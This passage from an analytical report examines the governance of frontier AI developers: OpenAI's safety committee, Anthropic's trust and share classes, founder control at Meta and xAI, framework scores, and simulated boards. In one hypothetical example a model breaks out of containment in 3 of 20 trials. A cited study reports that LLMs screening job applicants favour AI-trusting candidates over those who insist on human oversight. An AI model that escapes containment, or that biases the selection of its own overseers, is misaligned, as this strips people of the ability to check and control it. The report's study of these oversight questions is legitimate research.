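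The dismissals matter to the committee even if OpenAI's account of them is entirely correct. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members as well as executives. In the earlier hypothetical, such direct contact gave the board about a 70% chance of getting a full warning. If fear of dismissal halved the share of direct messages that got through, from 50% to 25%, that chance would fall to about 56%. OpenAI can reduce this fear by publishing the rules that employees must follow, without disclosing anyone's personnel file.

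### Capture, or management acting first?

The case for capture is mostly structural. Most of the committee's known members joined the board under Altman, most directors sat on both boards in early 2026, and management controls much of what the committee hears. No one outside OpenAI has been able to point to a time the committee overruled an executive. These facts show that capture is possible, but not that an independent committee would have decided anything differently.

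Evidence that oversight worked has the same weakness. OpenAI accepted costly delays, withheld a flagship model and appointed a public critic of the industry to the committee. A working committee would probably have favoured all of these steps, but executives could have taken each one without it. The breach had embarrassed the company and exposed it to legal risk. Staff were also pressing for caution, and 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Their power over the board brought Altman back in 2023, and this time it may have favoured safety.

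Management may also have acted first because it expected the committee to object. If an executive knows that the committee will block a model that exceeds its safety limits, she gains nothing by proposing the release, so she withdraws the model before the committee votes. A strong committee could influence every major decision this way without ever blocking a release. But the public record would look the same if the committee approved everything and executives happened to be cautious.

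The lack of a known veto is only weak evidence that a safety committee is captured. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an independent committee would overrule management in one major decision out of ten, and outsiders would hear about half of those cases. The chance of hearing about no vetoes in four decisions is then 0.95⁴, or 81%, compared with 100% for a captured committee that never overrules anyone. An observer who initially thought capture was 30% likely should raise that estimate to about 34%. The increase should be even smaller if strong committees often get their way without a vote.

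The dates of the committee's briefings would be better evidence of its influence. If executives dropped a launch soon after the committee questioned it, the committee could plausibly have influenced the decision even without a vote. Management would deserve the credit for a pause that directors learned about from the public announcement. OpenAI could publish those dates, and any conditions the committee imposed, without revealing how its models work.

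## Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt releases, while Anthropic relies more on the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and since the company went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders have had enough votes to elect the other three. This gives the trust's directors a formal majority, but whether the trust could keep it in a serious dispute depends on who can amend or dissolve the trust.

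### From the trustees to management

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the final prospectus requires them to give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. A trustee who wants to stay probably needs her colleagues' support every year, much as OpenAI's directors did under the 2016 bylaws.

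The trust has five positions, one of them vacant. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

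Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to judge people rather than models, but it would matter a great deal if the directors they appointed disagreed about a test result and the trustees had to decide whom to believe.

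Anthropic also describes the trustees as financially disinterested. That should exclude anyone who gains when the share price rises, but trustees could still receive a fee. A large fee would give a trustee a reason to avoid quarrels with the colleagues who can renew her term.

If management wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, the trustees cannot forbid the release themselves. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that the trust neither runs the company from day to day nor sets strategy in the board's place. The trustees can advise the directors, and if the four directors they elected will not act, three trustees can use the trust's single Class T share to remove and replace those four. The new directors can then outvote the other three and refuse the release or dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports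 that the trust can stop company decisions, but the prospectus describes only an indirect power to do so, by replacing directors.

Replacing directors takes time, while a company can release a model in a day. The new directors would also have to study the evidence and reach their own view. The threat of removal could work much faster if the sitting directors believed three trustees would agree to remove them.

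The trustees also need to know that a dangerous decision is coming. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the commentator loops (2026), examines the certificate of incorporation in force on 7 October. The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Neither example covers an ordinary product launch or a training run, so the trustees may depend on what directors and executives choose to tell them about those.

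### An empty seat on the board

In early October, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, held the two seats that common shareholders filled. Yasmin Razavi, the investor from Spark Capital, was a director elected by preferred shareholders.

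The vacancy left the trust without a working majority, because its three directors could be tied with the other three. Under the certificate loops examined, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a release. The trust had the legal power to fix this by filling the seat.

Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If whoever gives that approval could withhold it indefinitely, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats.

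Since the offering, shareholders fill the other three seats by general vote. The founders can decide whether Razavi or anyone else occupies the seat once reserved for preferred shareholders.

In late October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither man works for Anthropic, and loops infers that the trust elected both. The Standard does not report that the committee can halt a release. Two part-time directors, one of whom runs a large drug company, would struggle to examine many models closely without staff of their own.

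### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 divided its common stock into five classes. The arrangement took full effect when the offering closed on 20 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
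| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its 50.1%. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share. Four can normally decide, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally split the same way as those of the Class A holders, so the public investors decide the outcome.

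The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million for each of them, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. The founders appear to own about a fifth of Class A, based on the reported valuation and the known Class N holdings. If all seven voted those shares the same way as Class F, they would have about 60% of the general vote.

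The founders could keep their voting power after giving away most of their wealth. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and every founder has pledged to give away 80% of it. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F.

Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The trust keeps its right to elect directors, and Class A holders elect the rest. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow investors' efforts to replace the directors they elect.

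Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on that committee. The committee receives advance notice of new trustees, so an executive can learn who is about to join the trust, and object, before the appointment is final. The notice does not give the committee a veto, but it gives management a chance to influence the people who choose most of the board.

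### Who can amend or dissolve the trust

Two readings from October 2026 appear to conflict. loops found no provision in the certificate then in force that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock would end the trust's right to elect directors, but this required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. Three weeks later, thezvi concluded from the new filing that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them.

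Both readings can be right, because they concern different documents and such a power could be set out somewhere other than the certificate. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops presumes that this mechanism is in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which could limit the trust's choice of directors, was public in early October.

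Before the offering, supermajorities of several classes of stock could convert the Class T share if the trustees consented. Without that consent, opponents of the trust needed the large stockholder majority that Anthropic had described in 2023.

Since the offering, the founders have been able to win any ordinary vote with their 50.1%. If thezvi is right that they need the employees to overrule the trust, doing so must take more than that. The employees may take part through Class E stock, which gives them votes on a few matters and no share in profits. If founders and employees vote as separate groups and each decides by simple majority, four founders and just over half of the employees' votes would be enough to overrule the trust, and public investors would have no say.

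If the threshold were instead a supermajority of all votes, such as 75%, the founders would have about 60%, counting their ordinary shares, and would need another 15 points from the remaining 40. Employees who own Class A shares could supply some of these, but public investors might decide the result.

Under either rule, outside investors lost power in the offering. No one can now outvote the founders in the general vote, so investors cannot use it to abolish the trust unless the founders agree. This protects the trustees from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also means the people best placed to remove the trust include the executives its directors oversee.

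OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit to get Altman back. If thezvi's reading is correct, Anthropic's founders and employees could respond to Dario Amodei's dismissal by voting to change the trust, while keeping their jobs. Even if nobody called such a vote, the directors would have to consider the possibility before dismissing him. A long mandatory delay would weaken the threat, because a new chief executive would have time to win the staff's confidence.

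Fried and Reiter proposed making guardians accountable by letting investors remove them. Letting founders and employees remove them is different, because the guardians are supposed to restrain the founders.

If the Class T share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would be weak protection, because those provisions require little.

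### The dropped pledge to pause

A real safety decision tests the trust better than its legal powers alone do. The clearest case so far is the February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. One longtime critic says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

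The revised policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. thezvi finds a similar position in the October filing, in which Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but treats slowing development as something the whole industry must agree on.

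The main objection is that the old pledge was most useful when stopping would be expensive. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so the new condition may rule out a pause when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The company also judges the size of its own lead, and it has an interest in the result. A written rule also gives independent directors something to point to when management wants to continue. Without one, they have to persuade their colleagues that this particular model justifies stopping.

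Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees could therefore advise against a revision but not veto it. According to Zinner, they gained the right to elect four directors in February, so they had little time to use it before the policy changed. Anthropic does not appear to have published what the trustees advised or how individual directors voted.

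The revision suited the founders and investors, who stood to gain from continued development. But directors with no stake in the company could have accepted the argument about rivals, especially if they thought Anthropic was safer than its competitors. Or they might have kept the pledge and tried to persuade other developers to adopt it. The decision is therefore weak evidence of capture, although it shows that the structure did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing an important promise.

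On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei made a promise that sounded closer to the original policy. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. The quoted passage makes no exception for a close race, so Anthropic would have to wait until its safeguards were adequate even if it fell behind a rival. The policy as revised in February would not require it to wait in that case.

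### Protection from investors, or dependence on the founders

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft filing reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan as saying that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders did not previously have extra votes.

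Class F protects the company most in decisions that belong to shareholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus acknowledges Class F would make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder. A bidder would need the founders' support. Anthropic has also warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so shareholders would find it harder to claim that a costly pause had surprised them.

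The founders' votes matter less for an ordinary release, because shareholders do not vote on releases and the trust elects most of the board. Investors can still pressure the company through financing. Suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry no vote, but the suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. For instance, AMD will provide up to $2.5 billion more only as Anthropic receives and deploys its chips, so a pause that delayed deployment could also delay the money. Zinner cautions that holding these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

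The offering made such pressure easier to resist in the short run. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together these are about three and a half times the commitments due over the following year. But its total commitments are more than three times that cash, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, as The Tech Portal reports. The company could probably afford a pause of some months, but not years without revenue growth.

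Protection from investors helps safety only if the people who gain power are more cautious than investors would be. The Straits Times cites as a warning Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue. Some of Meta's shareholders were pressing for more caution, and management could ignore them.

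Anthropic spreads the founders' power among seven people, which makes it harder for any one of them to impose a reckless decision. But the seven have worked closely for years and left OpenAI together in 2020, so they may share blind spots. Even after giving away 80% of their equity, each would own stock worth about $4 billion at the offer price, which would give them a strong financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

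The trust supports the argument that Anthropic has moved the risk of capture from investors to founders more strongly than the three seats the founders elect. The founders' directors are a minority as long as the trust fills all four of its seats with independent people and keeps its powers. If the founders and employees can remove those powers, the trust keeps its majority only as long as enough of them allow it. No public evidence shows that the founders have used this leverage to change a safety decision, and they have had their special share only since November.

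Employees could therefore decide how independent the trust is in practice. Many may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. They also have money at stake. Most existing holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day. If a safety dispute reached a vote during that period, many employees would vote while still unable to sell most of their shares, and a long pause could reduce the value of those shares.

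## Developers controlled by one founder or a parent company

Meta and xAI each have one man who can choose the entire board, and Google DeepMind's parent company can choose its entire board. Anthropic's seven founders, by contrast, share their special votes and elect only three of seven directors.

Capture is harder to identify when one founder or a parent company controls the developer. A director whom the founder can replace at will might vote differently if she did not depend on him, but her vote would not change the outcome for long. If he chose her because she already agreed with him, there was little independent judgement to capture.

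These boards also have a different purpose. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are for-profit companies with no body charged with protecting a public mission, so their directors seldom betray such a mission when they approve a risky release. They are more likely to wrong the other shareholders, for instance by approving a deal that benefits only the founder.

Outside directors can still ask questions, record objections and resign in public, but none of this stops a release. The founder's judgement matters most, so who influences him and what he hears are also important. If everyone around him depends on his goodwill, he can be as badly informed as a captured board.

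### Who holds the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of directors. Meta's published safety framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, as reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) point out. Meta told the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it was drawing up a procedure for staff to report AI dangers. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, all of them inside management.

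Musk's control of xAI is tighter. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, so Musk chooses that majority while he holds most Class B votes, and he chooses the remaining directors while he holds most of the total vote. He held 85.1% of the total vote before the offering, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

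At SpaceX, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension funds objected in a letter described by Fortune (2026), pointing out that nobody can dismiss him unless he votes against himself. Fortune reports that the share structure would give him 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. At Tesla, by contrast, Musk said in 2024 that he wanted about 25% of the votes, which would be "not so much that I can’t be overturned".

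SpaceX planned a nine-member board chaired by Musk, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. IBTimes UK lists among its members the finance chief, Google executive Donald Harrison, and several venture capitalists, one of whom also sits on Tesla's board. Google competes with xAI, so Harrison may have his own reasons to care what xAI releases, but he cannot stop a release.

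xAI once had a public purpose in its charter. It became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, though it still described itself as one in court a year later. The institute's reviewers also criticised xAI's safety framework because it neither identifies who makes decisions nor provides for any advisory, audit or oversight body.

Alphabet is a less extreme case. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes between them, through shares with ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, and they would have to vote together to control the outcome of a shareholder vote. Google DeepMind is a unit within Alphabet, so its leaders answer to Google's executives before any question reaches Alphabet's board. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company, if any, could halt a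 deployment without the executives' agreement.

### DeepMind's attempt to separate

DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when Google bought the London company in 2014. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to Google's products.

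DeepMind's leaders failed to gain more independence from Google because they had already sold it the company. Google owned the research and paid for the computing, and the founders had no votes they could use to force a change. They could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff later did, but a new laboratory would have needed another rich backer with its own interests. The founders lacked legal power, but this was not capture, because Google owed them only the independence it had promised them.

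DeepMind's published rules have since become less specific about oversight. Version 2.0 of its safety framework named three internal councils that could review decisions. Version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still review decisions, but outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to.

### Scores for written rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scores 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower marks for vague wording such as "may consider". The table gives some of the governance scores for five American-owned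 developers.

| What the framework should provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% | 75% | At least 50% | 75% | 10% |
| A senior executive dedicated to risk | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
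| Internal audit of risk management | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| An oversight body besides the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall governance score | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

The overall score is a weighted average that also covers topics such as emergency procedures, protection for staff who speak up, and what the company tells the public and governments. The three developers controlled by a founder or a parent company all scored below the median of 20% for the 12 companies.

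Some high scores are for modest commitments. Anthropic scored 75% for outside audit because it commits to a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, though the review does not have to assess whether the safeguards work. OpenAI scored 90% because its safety committee has the right to review management's decisions and its board has the right to reverse them. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the score does not cover the February 2026 version.

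The *AI Safety Index* gives governance grades in a similar order: B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. Its reviewers considered whether each company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit, along with three items on whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the four items. The evidence on legal structure is thin for some developers. Meta's entry says only "For-profit company", and DeepMind's adds only "part of Google".

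The two assessments differ sharply on xAI's protections for whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75% for promising to protect employees who report problems, including to government agencies. According to the index, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, and the index gave the company a failing grade for governance as a whole.

### Are developers under one person's control less safe?

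These governance scores cannot show whether control by one person makes a developer less safe, because they partly measure control itself. A company with a trust or an independent safety committee earns marks for having one. Meta and xAI would therefore tend to score lower even if they made the same decisions as their rivals.

The index's grades in other areas are a better test. For harm from products already in use, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. For testing models before release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Meta and xAI, the two developers each controlled by one person, got the lowest grades in both areas.

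xAI's conduct also fits the claim. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left those limits out. It also replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers some information. A board with real independence might have asked why the limits had gone. But xAI may also have thought them badly chosen, and it did not publish its reasons.

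Even so, five companies are too few to establish a pattern. If control made no difference and every pair were equally likely to come last, Meta and xAI would be the bottom two one time in ten. Their two poor results are not independent evidence either, because the reviewers for both subjects came from the same panel of seven experts and may have carried an impression of a company from one subject to the other. The pattern is weaker still across all nine companies in the index, where Mistral, a French developer with three founders and many outside investors, had the lowest overall score. The researchers who linked co-option to chief executives' pay had far more data and still could not be sure of the size of the effect.

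The five developers also differ in many ways besides control. xAI dates from 2023 and grew very quickly, so it had less time to build a safety team. Meta is much older, and its advertising business pays for its AI work. Anthropic's founders set out to build a company around safety, and they would probably have hired safety researchers and tested models carefully under any legal structure. The unusual structure they chose may be more a result of the company's culture than a cause of its behaviour.

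Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, since its history and founder stay the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, and Musk controlled xAI before and after SpaceX bought it. One-person control cannot by itself explain why one company rose and the other fell. But it may make a company's safety depend more on what one person currently wants, which would produce large swings in both directions.

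Competition also seems to affect developers whatever their structure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic (which has a trust), OpenAI (a nonprofit parent), Google DeepMind (a corporate parent) and Meta (a controlling founder) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Scores for written policies add little to this argument, because a company can improve its score by rewriting a document. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that had SaferAI's help writing its framework, came second on governance with 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and warn that a developer may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI's safety committee earned one of the highest marks in the study for board oversight, yet no one outside the company can name a decision the committee overruled. To compare decisions, researchers would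 need to know what each developer's staff found before a release, who objected and what happened next.

### One person's power to stop

Some people see an advantage in one person's control. A founder who decides that a model is too dangerous can cancel it immediately. He does not need to persuade a majority, and shareholders who want the revenue cannot replace him. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Zuckerberg could announce a long pause and investors could not outvote him, while Meta's advertising would still cover the company's costs.

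Even if a founder controls the votes, his staff could still leave, as OpenAI's threatened to. Control of the votes therefore protects him better from shareholders than from employees. But employees would find it harder to change his mind by demanding his resignation, since he could refuse.

A founder also has as much to lose as anyone from a disaster that kills everybody, so even a selfish one would stop if he believed that outcome was likely. But most evidence of danger is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the model broke out in 3 of 20 trials, and the product team had a plausible reason to disregard the result. A founder who has staked his reputation on the launch may accept that reason, and if he does, nobody has the authority to make him reconsider.

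Whether a committee would do better than a single founder depends on how independently its members think. Suppose five directors each have a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model, and each decides independently. A majority will recognise it about 68% of the time. If they all follow a founder whose judgement is no better than theirs, the figure drops to 60%. A founder who is right 80% of the time would do better alone than the independent committee.

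The safety advantage comes from the power to stop a project, and a company can give that power to more people without giving anyone sole control. If any one of the five directors could halt the release, at least one would do so about 99% of the time, although such a company would also halt many safe models. A controlling founder can stop a project that everyone else wants to continue, but he can also restart one that his safety staff have stopped.

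## Simulations of captured and independent boards

A simulation of a release decision can change the directors on the board while keeping the evidence the same, which nobody can do with a real decision. Even simple arithmetic shows how much a few dependent directors can affect the outcome.

### How many captured directors it takes

Suppose a board of seven votes by majority on whether to release a model with a serious defect. Each independent director has a 0.3 probability of missing or excusing the defect and voting for release. A captured director always votes for release. The numbers are invented, and for now each director judges the evidence separately.

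If no director is captured, the release needs at least four mistaken votes out of seven. The probability of that is

35(0.3⁴)(0.7³) + 21(0.3⁵)(0.7²) + 7(0.3⁶)(0.7) + 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.126

so the board's flawed-approval rate is about 13%. With two captured directors, the release needs only two more votes from the other five, and the rate is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 5(0.3)(0.7⁴), or 47%. With three, one vote from the other four is enough, and the rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Four captured directors are a majority and always win.

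A minority of seats can therefore decide most votes. Executives who propose a release will normally vote for it, so their seats affect the calculation in the same way as captured ones, even if nobody has acted improperly.

If three directors are captured but each of the four independent ones can block a release, a flawed release passes only when all four wrongly approve it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). This rule also blocks many sound releases. If each independent director approves a sound release with probability 0.9, all four do so only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Requiring two of the four to object before a release is blocked would let through 95% of sound releases and 8% of flawed ones.

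All these figures change if the directors read the same biased briefing. Suppose management's summary hides the defect in a quarter of cases, and each independent director then approves with probability 0.9. In the other cases the summary is clear, and each approves with probability 0.1. Each director's average probability of approval is still 0.3, but the directors now tend to make mistakes in the same cases.

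| Board of seven | Flawed releases approved, separate judgements | Flawed releases approved, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| None captured | 13% | 25% |
| One captured | 26% | 26% |
| Two captured | 47% | 31% |
| Three captured | 76% | 51% |
| Four captured | 100% | 100% |
| Three captured, any two of the others can block | 8% | 24% |
| Three captured, any one of the others can block | 0.8% | 16% |

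The fully independent board now approves twice as many flawed releases, and the single-director veto lets through about 20 times as many, because four directors who have read the same misleading page catch few more flaws than one would. With two or three captured directors the rate falls, because they need only one or two mistaken colleagues, and those colleagues are now mistaken less often. That improvement depends on keeping the average at 0.3. If management could hide every defect, even a board with no captured members would approve 99.7% of flawed releases, and giving each of four directors a veto would still let 66% through.

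### Boards of AI personas

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated boards with a language model instead of fixed probabilities. They studied whether AI systems that screen job applicants favour people who trust AI, and what a board of such people would approve.

The screening stage used 566 real résumés from 24 occupations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote each introduction in four ways without changing the candidate's qualifications. In one version, the candidate expressed strong trust in AI. In a sceptical version, the candidate showed knowledge of AI but insisted on checking its work and keeping humans in charge. A neutral version treated AI as an ordinary tool, and a "generalist" version did not mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

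All seven models chose the trusting candidate over the sceptical one more often than the reverse. The margin (wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons) ranged from 42 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 81 for GPT-4o. Compared with the neutral version, the trusting candidate did better with some models and worse with others. The models consistently penalised caution, even for jobs such as chef, where views on AI hardly matter. A nominating committee that used such a model to screen candidates might lose those most inclined to check what management tells them.

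The effect was much weaker when the models compared different people. GPT-4o's preference for trusting over sceptical candidates fell from 81 points to 6, because differences in experience and qualifications decided most comparisons. Mao and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model score merit separately from attitude. This reduced several of GPT-4o's other preferences, but the neutral candidate's lead over the sceptical one only fell from 79 points to 78.

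For the second stage, Mao and colleagues built four new boards instead of using the candidates chosen in the first. Each board had five copies of GPT-4o with the same attitude, so the results show what might happen if biased selection went as far as it could. GPT-4o also wrote the proposals, checked them, and produced an analysis that every board received. About half the proposals would have handed executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest were ordinary operational changes. Each flawed proposal was persuasive but contained one fatal defect visible in the text, such as a breach of regulations, contradictory figures, or unlimited authority for unsafe actions. The directors rated each proposal's feasibility, risk and strategic fit, then decided by majority vote.

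| Board's attitude to AI | Approved: flawed plans to delegate to AI | Approved: other flawed plans | Approved: all flawed plans | Approved: all sound plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100% | 72% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| Neutral | 95% | 58% | 77.0% | 100% |
| Generalist | 55% | 47% | 51.4% | 97.5% |
| Sceptical | 13% | 17% | 14.9% | 97.5% |

Mao and colleagues count 154 proposals, but each text appears twice, once labelled as the work of an AI and once as the work of a human. The published percentages fit 77 distinct proposals, 37 flawed and 40 sound. The trusting board's 86.5% approval rate for flawed proposals is therefore 64 approvals in 74 votes, compared with 11 approvals by the sceptical board. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the seven-vote gap between the trusting and neutral boards could be.

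The labels mainly affected the sceptical board. It approved 8 of the 37 flawed proposals when they carried a human label and 3 when they carried an AI label, while the trusting board approved the same number under both labels.

Scepticism did almost no harm in this simulation, since the sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting one. The voting model suggests that strictness usually has drawbacks. The proposals may explain the difference, because the sound ones came with suitable controls and each flawed one had a defect that a careful reader could find. None resembled the dispute over 3 breakouts in 20 trials, in which both sides have a reasonable argument.

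### Why an attitude is only a stand-in for capture

Capture requires dependence, and the trusting directors in this study depended on nobody. No chief executive had appointed them or could remove them, and no investor gained from their votes. They also seem to have believed in what they approved. They rated the risk of flawed plans to delegate decisions to AI at about 5 out of 10 on average, while the sceptics rated it at about 8. They were also more confident than the sceptics.

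This resembles incompetence as much as cultural capture. Mao and colleagues changed the directors' beliefs but not their dependence on anyone, so their experiment cannot show how dependence would affect a vote.

The prompts also determined part of the result. The sceptical directors were instructed that human oversight was "non-negotiable" and the trusting ones that AI was "the best path forward", so the two boards predictably disagreed about giving power to AI. The 55-point gap on ordinary flawed proposals is more interesting because those proposals had nothing to do with AI. At least in GPT-4o, an instruction to trust AI seems to have weakened scrutiny in general.

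Five copies of one model with the same instructions and briefing are also closer to one director voting five times than to five colleagues. Mao and colleagues did not test mixed boards, which they list as future work. A mixed board might have done much better than the trusting one if a single sceptic had pointed out the defect, or no better if the majority had ignored the warning.

### Changing the structure instead of the people

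*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) came closer to testing institutions because it varied how authority was divided among AI agents. Each agent played a government body, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. A separate "game master" program passed on messages and worked out the consequences of each action.

S P and Kumaraguru used three structures, which they labelled "communist", "socialist" and "us_federal". The "communist" structure had 21 agents and concentrated executive authority in a party leadership and a central planning body. The "socialist" structure had 23 agents, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court, and labour and cooperative bodies that took part in policy. The "us_federal" structure had 28 agents, separated the executive from the legislature and the courts, and added an audit office and independent regulators.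 S P and Kumaraguru warn that the results are not evidence about real countries.

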